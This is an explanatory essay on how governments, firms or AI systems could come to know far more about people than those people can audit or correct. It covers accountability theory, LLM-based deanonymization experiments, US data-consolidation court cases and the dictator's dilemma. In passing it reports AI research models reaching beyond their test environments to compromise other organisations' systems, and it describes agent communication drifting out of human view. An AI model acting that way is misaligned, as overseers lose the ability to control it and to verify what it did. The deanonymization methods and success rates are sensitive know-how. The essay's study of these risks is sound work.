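# When an institution or AI system knows ever more about people who can no longer check it: a catastrophic-risk scenario

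## What the scenario is

In this scenario, a government, a company or an AI system learns more and more about the people it deals with, while those people lose the ability to find out what it does and to stop it. Several writers on AI governance think this combination could lead to catastrophe. The knowledge gives its holder power over people, and without checks nobody can take that power back. The scenario can start without bad intent, in an office whose staff want to do their jobs well.

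Suppose a national welfare agency links every public record it can reach, including tax returns, rents, school attendance, prescriptions and police reports. As a result, fraud falls, and people who never knew they could claim a benefit start to receive it. The agency then automates its casework, so that software scores each claim, sets the payment and writes the letter. A parliamentary committee oversees the agency, and in the early years it does this reasonably well, because its staff can ask for a file and phone the caseworker who handled it. Ten years later, there are no caseworkers left to phone, and the committee reads a quarterly summary written by the agency. According to the summary, errors are down, but the committee cannot tell whether this is true.

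The agency is invented, but its parts are familiar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI risks, lists automated administration without meaningful oversight among the ways states could concentrate power.

### Two quantities that move

One quantity is how much the actor knows about its subjects. The actor here is the agency, but in other cases it may be a company, a small group or an AI system. The subjects are everyone the actor acts on, including the committee's members, who also file tax returns and collect prescriptions.

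The other quantity is the subjects' ability to audit and correct the actor. Auditing means finding out what the actor does and why, using evidence it does not control. Correcting means changing its behaviour, replacing its leaders or shutting it down, against its wishes if necessary.

The difference between what the actor knows about its subjects and what they know about it is the information gap. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) describes users who cannot see the control room "even while it can see them". The gap can widen even while the subjects are learning, so long as the actor learns faster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put a related idea into a line of algebra. They take the consequential capabilities of AI systems at a given time, subtract the combined capacity of people and institutions to understand and restrain those systems, and call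 the result the capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

G grows whenever the first term rises faster than the second. Neither term has an agreed unit, as they admit, so the formula is shorthand. They add that safeguards may still have an adequate margin when the gap is growing, and that an arrangement with a constant gap may already be unsafe. The same caution applies to the information gap. An agency that knows ten times more about rents than it used to is not dangerous for that reason alone, provided an inspector can still walk in and open the files; the worry arises when the inspector's powers shrink.

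Audit and correction are separate powers, and a committee can have one without the other. Suppose a programmer leaves the agency and gives the committee a copy of the scoring rules, which lower the score of anyone who has filed a complaint. The committee now has real evidence, but it may still be unable to act on it, because its mandate lets it publish a report but not order a change. The minister could order one, but the agency warns that switching off the software would stop payments to nine million households, and no second system exists. So the abuse continues with the committee's full knowledge. Conversely, a committee might have the power to dismiss the director but never find a reason to, because it sees only flattering summaries.

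Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste or mismanagement but usually cannot enforce a remedy, as Bovens pointed out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). They rely on parliament to press a minister, who then presses the agency.

Hearing about a problem from the actor responsible is different from auditing it. Holz's 2026 article in *Science*, *Who checks what AI can do?*, discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The public learned of the incidents because the companies chose to report them, for which Holz gives them credit. But nobody outside the companies had any way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

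### Accountability and delegation

Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions. It can then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls these three parts transparency, answerability and sanctionability.

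Transparency is the weakest of these by itself. Bovens says open government is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because open files do not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise them. He also says that whoever gives an account must possibly face consequences, formal or informal, since otherwise they are only providing non-committal information.

The welfare committee formally passes this test, because the agency reports to it, answers its questions and could suffer for a bad answer. But accountability defined this way starts with the actor's own account of itself. To judge whether an arrangement is any good, Bovens asks the harder question of whether the forum has enough power of inquiry to reveal corruption or mismanagement, and strong enough sanctions to deter it. That is close to asking about audit and correction, and the committee fails on both counts.

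Parliaments get into this position because delegation is useful. Economists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task and some authority to make decisions, and an agent, who carries out the task and usually knows more about it. A democracy is a chain of these relations, in which voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Each agent is accountable to the principal who delegated to them.

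In 1976, Jensen and Meckling gave the standard account of the costs of delegation, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The principal, who delegates the work, spends money on monitoring, and the agent spends money on bonding, which means committing itself to limits on what it can do. The residual loss is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. Giving an AI agent wider permissions saves the principal reviewing time but raises the residual loss. Incentive pay, the usual way to correct a manager's behavior, has no effect on an AI agent, which leaves monitoring and built-in constraints. The duty to disclose that the law places on human agents is also hard to apply to AI agents because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, researchers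 do not yet know how to establish what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports that accurately.

None of this is alarming in itself, since patients know less than their surgeons and medicine still works. Ordinarily, though, the agent knows more about the task. Rost raises the possibility of an inverted relation, in which the agent understands the principal far better than the principal understands the agent. The welfare agency is partly in this position because it holds the committee members' own records and could work out which kind of summary satisfies each member.

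In Rost's contrast case, the central bank, one check can be weak while the others hold. The bank's reasoning may be obscure, but its governor still has to testify before legislators, who have staff economists and can eventually appoint someone else. Rost argues that if the agent far exceeds its overseers in every relevant respect, the checks fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the agent's performance for themselves. This is a conceptual argument about a hypothetical superintelligent authority, so it proves nothing about welfare agencies. But it suggests asking, in any real case, whether people still have one working check they could use to repair the others.

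### The Horvitz and West editorial

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, described the AI version of the scenario in *A narrowing window to understand AI*, published in *Science* in 2026. The piece is an editorial, according to Tech Xplore's *Human understanding of AI can't keep up with its advancement, researchers say* (2026), so it offers an argument rather than experimental results.

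They describe three trends, which TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* sets out with quotations:

- AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding.
- AI agents increasingly exchange messages with one another, and those messages may drift away from language and reasoning that people can follow.
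- Agents that stay with a person for a long time can build a detailed model of that person, including "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging".

The combined claim is that AI's understanding of people deepens as people's understanding of AI declines, though "declines" may be too strong. Researchers have methods for examining the inside of AI models, and Rost notes that these now work on models in commercial use, although they identify individual features and don't explain whole decisions. People's knowledge of AI could therefore grow and still fall behind what oversight requires. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough for the scenario. According to TechRadar, Horvitz and West hold that even partial insight is worth having if it lets people catch risks before they become too embedded to undo.

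The other half of the claim also has a gap. An assistant's model of its user becomes knowledge of a population only if a company, a state or the AI system itself can draw on many such models and act on them.

The editorial's least technical warning, that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", may be its most useful. On this account, audits could end without anyone preventing them. The welfare committee, for example, could stop asking for files years before the agency stops supplying them.

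### Who the actor can be

A state can compel people to hand over records and use police to enforce its decisions. A company usually depends on customers who could in principle leave, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* observes that private firms already determine access to credit and jobs through opaque algorithms. It adds that people might come to need AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations in order to take part in society. An AI system counts as the actor when it holds the knowledge and acts on it with little human direction. Correcting it then means retraining it or shutting it down. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and treats AI as a holder of power in its own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises.

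Mixed cases are probably more realistic. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional one. The US government places all AI development under a classified Oversight Council with nine seats. A company called Apex AI gets three of them and also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. Some years later, AI systems belonging to Apex and a second firm draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. The two firms' security protocols also determine what information reaches the other members, which puts those members in the same position as the welfare committee.

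It is hard to say whether the actor in that story is the government, the firms or the software. Bovens calls the general difficulty the problem of many hands, since outsiders can rarely work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. This makes correction harder, because the firms' systems keep running after a parliament replaces the officials, and the council still depends on the firms after a court fines them.

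### Neighbouring problems

Wealth matters in this scenario when it buys a way out of audit and correction. Ordinary inequality, however severe, is not enough. 80,000 Hours reports that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day while the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion, but also that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. A billionaire remains subject to audit and correction if the tax office can open their accounts and a court can fine them.

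In this scenario, elections and committee hearings may continue as before but no longer make any difference. A coup, by contrast, is sudden, and people generally know afterwards who took what. An AI-enabled coup could start or finish the process, but 80,000 Hours notes that seizing one institution, even a powerful one, falls well short of controlling all the important decisions.

An intelligence service that knows an enormous amount about a population is also outside the scenario if inspectors can read its raw files without asking permission and a legislature or court can stop an operation. Bovens's question about powers of inquiry and deterrent sanctions is a fair test of whether oversight is effective. A service whose oversight board only receives briefings would fail that test.

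### When it would be a catastrophe

The welfare agency's treatment of complainants would be a serious scandal, but it would be a catastrophe only if it also met three conditions. It would have to affect at least the population of a whole country. It would have to do those people severe harm or end their ability to govern themselves. And it would have to be irreversible in practice, so that nobody had a realistic way to undo it for a very long time (the literature calls this lock-in).

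Some definitions are stricter. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* requires that AI let a single actor or small group acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the resulting order. Sienicki and Sienicki describe humanity as a whole permanently losing meaningful influence over its long-term course, along with any realistic means of restoring it. They allow that this could happen amid material prosperity, which is why loss of self-government belongs in the definition separately from harm.

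### The chain of claims

Getting from a well-informed agency to an outcome of that kind takes several steps, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki make this a rule of method: every arrow in such a chain needs its own argument. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route, though another route may remain open. The arithmetic of chains also favours some restraint. If six steps each had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened (made-up numbers), the whole chain would have a chance of about 26 per cent. On the other hand the steps can feed one another, since an agency with a hold over its committee will find it easier to keep the committee ignorant. The scenario needs all of the following to be true:

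1. The actor's knowledge of its subjects grows, and it is knowledge the actor can use, accurate enough to predict or steer what they do. A heap of records would not suffice.
2. The subjects lose the ability to audit the actor. The evidence may disappear, or become too hard to interpret, or come only from the actor.
3. The actor turns the information gap into power over its subjects, including the people formally in charge of overseeing it.
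4. Correction fails. Those who learn of the harm cannot stop it, because the actor resists or because they depend on it too heavily to go through with the attempt.
5. The actor's position becomes steadily harder to change, and does so faster than rivals, courts, successors or the actor's own mistakes can undo it.
6. The result covers at least a whole country, does severe harm or ends self-government, and leaves no realistic way back for a very long time.

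## How an actor comes to know more about people

The first link in the chain is the welfare agency's usable knowledge of its subjects, which it gains in four steps. It collects records, matches those that concern the same person, infers things nobody told it, and predicts what people will do next. Before AI, clerks with filing cabinets could do all of this for a few hundred people. Computers extended it to millions, provided the records were neat tables. AI extends it to letters, photographs and conversations, which until recently a person had to read or look at one by one.

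### Collection

Events such as a rent payment or a face passing a camera create records, usually with a time and place. Many records begin as by-products. A pharmacy, for example, keeps a list of prescriptions so that its staff can spot dangerous combinations, not to find out who is depressed.

Collecting information about people is often easier than reviewing it. Even the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had this problem with its paper files. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) describes China's Sharp Eyes programme as a national network of over 200 million cameras equipped with AI. If each guard could watch ten screens, monitoring every camera around the clock in three shifts would take more than 60 million guards, so without software most of the footage would go unseen.

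A government may also be able to collect data without asking the company that holds it. According to Barez and colleagues, India's Central Monitoring System lets officials tap communications without going through the service provider, so citizens cannot tell when their communications have been tapped.

### Linkage

Linkage means working out which records in separate databases concern the same person, so that partial records can be combined into a fuller one. This is trivial when the databases all include national identity numbers, but everyday facts about a person work nearly as well.

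Suppose a hospital releases patient data for research. It deletes the names but leaves the postcode, date of birth and sex. The postcode has 10,000 residents, with ages spread evenly over 80 years, which gives 80 × 365 = 29,200 possible dates of birth. Sex doubles that to 58,400 combinations. For any one patient, the average number of other residents with the same combination is

9,999 / 58,400 ≈ 0.17

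The chance that nobody else shares a patient's combination of the three facts, none of which is secret, is about e^(−0.17), or 84 per cent. So anyone with a list of the residents and their birthdays can name the patient in roughly five out of six medical files.

Real birthdays and ages are less evenly spread than this. If 3,000 of the residents are students born within the same four years, they share only 2,922 combinations, and each student has on average about one double. Another fact, such as their course, would separate most of those pairs. By contrast, a woman of 97 is very unlikely to have a double.

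The estimate is close to what researchers have found in real populations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, date of birth and gender could single out 87 per cent of people in the United States. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a few film preferences. De Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where a person was at four points in time was enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in mobile phone data.

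These older methods compare matching columns of data, such as ratings with ratings or dates with dates. They are of little use on a thousand forum comments or a drawer of letters to a welfare office, because such text has no columns for the writer's age or occupation, and someone had to read it to fill them in. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now do that reading.

### Inference

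An actor can use what people have disclosed to infer probable facts that they haven't disclosed. Suppose a claimant writes to the agency to ask for a later appointment. She mentions that she comes off shift at seven, that the number 14 bus no longer runs, and that she has had nobody to mind the children since March. An experienced caseworker with time to read the letter would guess that she works nights, could probably name her neighbourhood, and would suspect that a partner has recently left.

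A language model picks up much the same clues. Lermen and colleagues say, as Staab and colleagues did before them, that the models do not necessarily outdo a skilled investigator but do lower the cost. The experiments by Lermen and colleagues measure this on a task that combines inference with linkage: finding the person behind an anonymous account.

In the first experiment, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because their profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts, including facts it had inferred about the person's career and interests, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to name each person from the summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 per cent), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and made no guess for the rest. Each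 attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

However, people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited profiles in their study are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The success rate would be lower for careful people, but nobody can test it properly without unmasking people who want to stay anonymous.

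A second experiment searched in the other direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. The researchers tuned the system to propose a match only when it was very confident, so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct. At that setting it found 45.1 per cent of the people, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from having a language model compare the best candidates and reason about them. Without that step, when the researchers used language models only to search for similar profiles, the figure was 4.4 per cent.

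A larger crowd gives less protection than one might expect. With the looser requirement that 90 per cent of proposed matches be correct, the system found 68 per cent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 27 per cent among 100 million candidates, but they have not tested this. In these trials the right account was always in the pool. Investigators often look for someone who isn't there, and then more of the proposed matches are wrong. The experiments also didn't measure how often a single inference, such as a guess at someone's occupation, is correct. They show that enough of the inferences are right to identify a person when combined.

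The price matters more to the scenario than the exact success rate, because agencies have long been able to investigate anyone they chose but could not afford to investigate everyone. If an investigator needed two hours per household, looking into all nine million households that depend on the welfare agency would occupy about 11,000 investigators for a year. At $1 to $4 per household instead, the work would cost between $9 million and $36 million, and the agency could repeat it the next year. This estimate gives only the scale, because examining a household's file is a different task from examining a forum account.

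### Prediction

The agency bases its predictions on old cases whose outcomes it knows. It might take 100,000 past claims, mark the ones in which inspectors found fraud, and use software to look for patterns that distinguish them. The software then scores each new claim by how similar claims turned out, so a claimant who has done nothing wrong can still get a high score.

Governments already use data about people to make predictions about them. Barez and colleagues list a Dutch system called SyRI, which scored people for the risk of welfare fraud, and a Danish child-welfare pilot called Gladsaxe. Their most severe case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, in western China, which combines camera footage with data from Wi-Fi and police checkpoints and flags people or groups as "risky" based on their behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe this as a move from documenting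 offences to anticipating them. But a government can use a prediction system without its predictions being accurate, and police can detain the people it flags whether or not they were going to do anything.

Older scoring systems based their predictions on data in columns, such as income or number of children. With a language model, the agency can also use the claimant's letters and the transcripts of her phone calls. It can rescore her whenever a new record arrives, whereas a caseworker might have opened her file once a year.

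It is more valuable to predict how someone would respond to different treatment. An agency may be able to tell from its records that a man is likely to miss his appointment, but not whether a text message or a stern letter would bring him in. To learn that, the agency has to try both on many people and record what happens. An actor that deals with the same population every day can easily run such trials and so begin to learn how to steer people, whereas an outsider with a stolen copy of the database cannot run them at all.

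### A state that merges its databases

The best-documented current case of a government linking records is in the United States. On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (White House, 2025), which required the heads of federal agencies to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, and to allow agencies to share and combine them. Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw or change internal guidance that stood in the way. The order also required them to secure "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, even where a third party stores it. All these requirements applied only as far as the law permits.

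The stated purpose was to remove duplication and to detect overpayments and fraud. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) refers to eliminating "information silos". The invented welfare agency had the same purpose. It is a reasonable one, because an office that cannot see the register of deaths will keep making payments to people who have died.

Schwartz and Trujillo (2026), in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, call this consolidation unlawful and divide it into three waves. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the policy. In the first wave, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team the administration set up to cut spending, gained access to the data. In the second, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) received records. In the third, the administration tried to purge state voter rolls by matching them against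 federal data.

A federal court in New York has since ruled on part of the first wave. It found that the Office of Personnel Management broke the law when it disclosed millions of federal employee records to DOGE agents, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026). The court will decide on a remedy later.

In the second wave, ICE asked the tax service, the IRS, for the last known addresses of as many as 1.28 million people. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* reports that the law requires ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer it asks about, but that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in an address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. The IRS had handed over 47,289 records when a judge blocked the policy, and an appeals court upheld the block in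 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure automated the review of millions of records "without any individual review".

An exchange like this does not require advanced AI, since it consists of matching fields in tables. It does show that removing the human reader can also remove a check. Having an employee open each request is slow and expensive, but that employee might have noticed that the address was blank and could have objected.

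The third wave involved SAVE, a system that government agencies had used since 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for benefits. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to Social Security records, which also cover citizens, and opened it to bulk searches of voters. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how a search works. A state uploads a voter's name, date of birth, or full or partial Social Security number. The system passes this to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a match and sends DHS the person's full name, full Social Security number, date of birth and citizenship status. The state learns only whether the system can confirm citizenship. DHS can therefore end up with more information about the voter than the state submitted or receives back.

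In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck the new version down. MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database* reports that she found the agencies had combined data they knew to be unreliable, and that states were removing citizens from the voter rolls because of it. No agency had published the required notice or invited public comment before the launch. The government's lawyers had replied that only a small number of naturalised voters might have inaccurate records, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*.

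On 25 September the Supreme Court let the system run again while the case continues. The majority reasoned that a 1996 immigration law bars anyone from restricting the flow of citizenship information to DHS, whatever other statutes say, and that it probably overrides the privacy laws Sooknanan had relied on. Three of the nine justices dissented. Justice Jackson wrote that burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. She also objected that the majority had interpreted the statute for the first time without full briefing or oral argument, according to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*. The decision is provisional, but if its reasoning holds, one exception in an immigration law could greatly weaken the privacy statutes.

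Reichmann also describes a separate "data lake" at the immigration service, which combines records from sources that may contain information about immigrants, including tax, employment, medical and biometric records. It includes the Social Security numbers of millions of Americans. The legality of sharing data for such stores is unsettled. In early November 2026 the health department was still asking a New York judge to end a suit over its data transfers to DHS, according to Lee (2026), in *HHS Seeks To End Suit Over Aid Recipient Data Sharing*.

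The courts have slowed the consolidation without clearly stopping it, and in the tax case their order came after the IRS had already shared tens of thousands of records. Even if a judge orders an agency to delete a file, an officer who has read the address in it still knows it. The appeals judges wrote that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

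### Companies

A company collects information about people mainly by offering them something they want. A doorbell camera reassures the householder and also films the street. Amazon's Ring, which sells such doorbells, had more than 1,300 partnerships with American police forces before it paused its portal for police requests in 2024, according to Barez and colleagues. Police in several countries use Clearview AI, which recognises faces using images from social media. In both cases the state gains information it did not have to collect itself, and the people who installed the doorbells or posted the pictures mostly did so for other reasons.

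Companies also sell tools for linking data. Barez and colleagues report that the value of European public-sector contracts held by Palantir, a data-analysis firm, grew from tens of millions of euros in 2016 to hundreds of millions in 2024. Contract values are a measure of government demand for such tools, but they provide little evidence of what Palantir itself learns, since a software supplier need not keep a copy of its customer's data.

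### AI assistants

People write to an AI assistant in whole sentences and give their reasons. Suppose someone asks about the side effects of an antidepressant on Monday, asks for help with a resignation letter on Wednesday, and asks on Friday whether a landlord can evict them in winter. A pharmacy, an employer and a court might each hold one of these facts, and an agency that wanted all three would have to link their databases. The assistant's operator has all three under one account, and may also have the person's own explanation of how they are connected, which no public register contains.

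Horvitz and West gave no measurements to support their warning about assistants that model their users. The nearest evidence comes from one of the re-identification experiments. Anthropic, an AI company, had an AI system interview 125 scientists about their use of AI and published the conversations after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues used their agent to try to identify the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 of the names to be right, though they had to check by hand and cannot be certain. For the other 22, the agent refused or made no guess.

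Scientists with published papers are easier to trace than most people, and those in the experiment were talking about work. A private conversation might contain fewer searchable facts but far more that the speaker would hate to see made public. The experiment measures only what an outsider can do with a redacted transcript. The company that runs a paid assistant usually already has the customer's name and card number, so it doesn't have to work out who they are. What it can learn about them depends on what it stores and on whether its own rules, its contracts or the law let anyone search the conversations. If the assistant ran on the user's own device and sent nothing back, the company would have no conversations to search.

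### Why the knowledge gathers in few hands

Databases are generally more valuable when combined. A register of rents or a list of prescriptions reveals little by itself, but someone who holds both can see who started taking sleeping pills after a rent rise. Five databases can form 10 pairs and ten can form 45, so each addition offers more new combinations than the one before. Most of the combinations will be useless, but the holder of the largest collection still has the most to gain from another database and can often pay the most for it.

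A further experiment by Lermen and colleagues provides some evidence that details which reveal little individually can identify people when combined. They split the film discussions of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two halves and tried to match the halves. Among users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, they matched 3.1 per cent, with 90 per cent of the proposed matches correct. Among those with ten or more films in common, they matched 48.1 per cent.

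A second process is a feedback loop between data and users. More data improves a service's predictions, which makes it more useful and attracts more users, who supply more data. Users also have a reason to stay with an assistant that remembers their last two years, because a rival would have to start from nothing. The strength of this process will vary, because a fifth year of prescription records adds less than the first, and a competitor with a better model may need less data.

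The skill of interpreting data may even be spreading. The re-identification experiments used commercially available models, and much of the material was on the open web, so a stalker or a journalist can now do some of what once took a team of investigators. But neither has access to tax files or to other people's conversations with an assistant. As more people become able to interpret data, exclusive access to records becomes the scarcer advantage, and states and large firms have most of that access.

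A state doesn't need to attract customers, and its collections can grow when it finds new uses for old data. SAVE began as a way to check noncitizens who claimed benefits and was later used to check voters. When the Justice Department sued Delaware for its full voter list, including Social Security numbers, it said the list would help it ensure the integrity of elections. WHYY's *Judge rejects feds’ attempt to obtain Delaware’s private voting data* reports that, according to an ACLU lawyer in the case, the department also reserved the right to pass the data to DHS.

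The judge dismissed that suit in November 2026. A lawyer on the winning side counts 28 federal district courts that have rejected such demands, which is every court with an active case. *DOJ Loses Bid To Revive Voter Roll Checks Ahead Of Election* (Berg, 2026) reports that another judge, in Washington, has struck down the department's policy of collecting the lists to compare them with immigration databases, and that on 2 November she refused to suspend her order during the appeal. There is real pressure to combine records in a single collection, but it can fail where someone else holds the records and has the legal standing to refuse, as Delaware could because it still held its voter list.

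## Why watching people can still leave the watcher ignorant

Suppose claimants hear that the welfare agency's software lowers the score of anyone who has filed a complaint, and many stop complaining. The agency's managers see complaints fall by half and conclude that the service has improved. They have more data than ever, but they know less about what claimants think than they did when more people complained.

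The most serious objection to the first step in this scenario is that people who fear an actor change what they say and do. Everything the actor infers or predicts rests on those words and actions, so software that can read a million letters is of limited use if the letters are insincere.

### Hidden opinions

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) calls this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person privately holds. *Reputational Self-Censorship* treats self-censorship as a weak form of it, because people who censor themselves only withhold the truth. An analyst may notice that people are silent, but insincere praise looks the same as sincere praise.

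Kuran studied revolutions that nobody had expected. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can bring many of them into the open. Suppose ten neighbours all want the mayor gone. The first will protest alone, the second will join if she sees one other person, the third if he sees two, and so on up to the tenth. All ten end up protesting. If the second neighbour instead waits until she sees two others, nobody joins the first, and the other nine seem content. A survey answered honestly would give the same result in both cases, since all ten want the mayor gone. To predict the protest, the mayor would need to know how many protesters each neighbour is waiting to see, and the neighbours may not know that themselves.

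In Persuasion, an online magazine, Kuran gives the example of Lenin, who told an audience just weeks before the February Revolution of 1917 that he would never see the great revolution.

### The dictator's dilemma

Ronald Wintrobe, who studied the political economy of dictatorship, described the same problem from the ruler's side in 1998. In this "dictator's dilemma", the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so gaining power gives him "more reason" to be afraid. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist leader of Romania. In late 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest, expecting support from a crowd that party officials had assembled. The crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

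Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that local officials may leave incidents out of their reports when their superiors want stability, and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Firms that sell surveillance systems also have a reason to overstate how reliable the systems are. A leader who sees the resulting figures on a screen may trust them more than he would trust a nervous subordinate.

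Gehlbach and colleagues ask whether any of this makes a repressive ruler less secure. In their model, the ruler sees whether the public appears to support him and then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. A popular ruler always sees support. An unpopular one sees it with probability q, which rises with repression because more people pretend. If p is the chance that he is popular, judged beforehand, then after seeing support he should believe that

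P(popular | support) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that p is 40 per cent. In a mild regime where q is 10 per cent, public support raises the ruler's estimate of his popularity to 87 per cent. In a harsh regime where q is 90 per cent, it raises the estimate only to 43 per cent, so he learns almost nothing from the cheering.

But repression also makes mobilising cheaper, because the ruler already pays the security forces. The harsh ruler therefore mobilises regardless of how popular he thinks he is, and the opposition stays at home. A moderately repressive ruler is in more danger. If q is 50 per cent, public support leaves him 57 per cent sure that he is popular. If mobilising would cost him half of what his office is worth, he does better not to mobilise. The opposition may then mobilise, and if it does, he has a 43 per cent chance of losing power.

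In this model, the ruler who knows least can be perfectly safe. That result depends on assuming that mobilising always works, but real rulers cannot count on this because soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Still, Wintrobe's argument had tied being secure to being well informed, and the model separates the two.

### An experiment with censorship AI

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, says the historian Yuval Harari was wrong to argue in 2018 that AI would turn the dictator's wish to gather all information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell describes a supporting experiment that Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, ran for a paper on what Yang called the Digital Dictator's Dilemma.

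Yang began with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (2023), they dated from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, so Yang treated them as a fair record of what people thought. He also had the model a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity, so he could identify the posts a censor would now block. He could then simulate people who had learned not to write such posts, or who wrote things they did not believe, and test how well an AI system trained on the distorted data performed.

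According to Yang's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reprints, the system's accuracy fell as prior censorship and repression rose. It fell further in a simulated crisis, when people began to say what they really thought. This makes sense because a filter learns to recognise a forbidden complaint from examples. If fear has kept the complaint off the network for years, the filter will have had few examples to learn from before thousands of people post it in the same week.

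Farrell reports that adding more of the same data made a negligible difference. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved accuracy significantly. According to Pluralistic, the system still did much worse than one trained on undistorted posts.

The experiment has limits. Yang simulated the self-censorship, and even the early pandemic posts came from people who had lived with censorship for decades. His system also had to recognise sensitive posts, which is a different task from identifying who wrote them or predicting what those people will do.

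The Twitter result partly undermines the objection, because it means an actor can improve its data by collecting text from places where people speak freely. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, make the general point that data from democracies can inform AI that authoritarian governments use for repression. But there may not be enough freely written text in the right language. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that Baidu Baike, a government-backed Chinese encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is banned in China, has 1.3 million. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software on each encyclopedia and found that the two versions learned very different associations for concepts such as democracy and freedom.

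A government can also leave people some ways to express their views. Some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how China leaves the internet open enough to monitor opinion while preventing people from using it to organise. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) cites research by King, Pan and Roberts which found that Chinese censors prioritise posts linked to collective action rather than removing all criticism equally. Later studies found that they also target challenges to the Communist Party's primacy. Plenty of criticism once got through. Qin, Strömberg and Wu examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions on subjects such as protests and corruption.

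### The calibration dilemma

Even accurate data would leave a second problem, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the police act. A higher threshold misses more real opponents, but a lower one catches more innocent people, who may then turn against the government.

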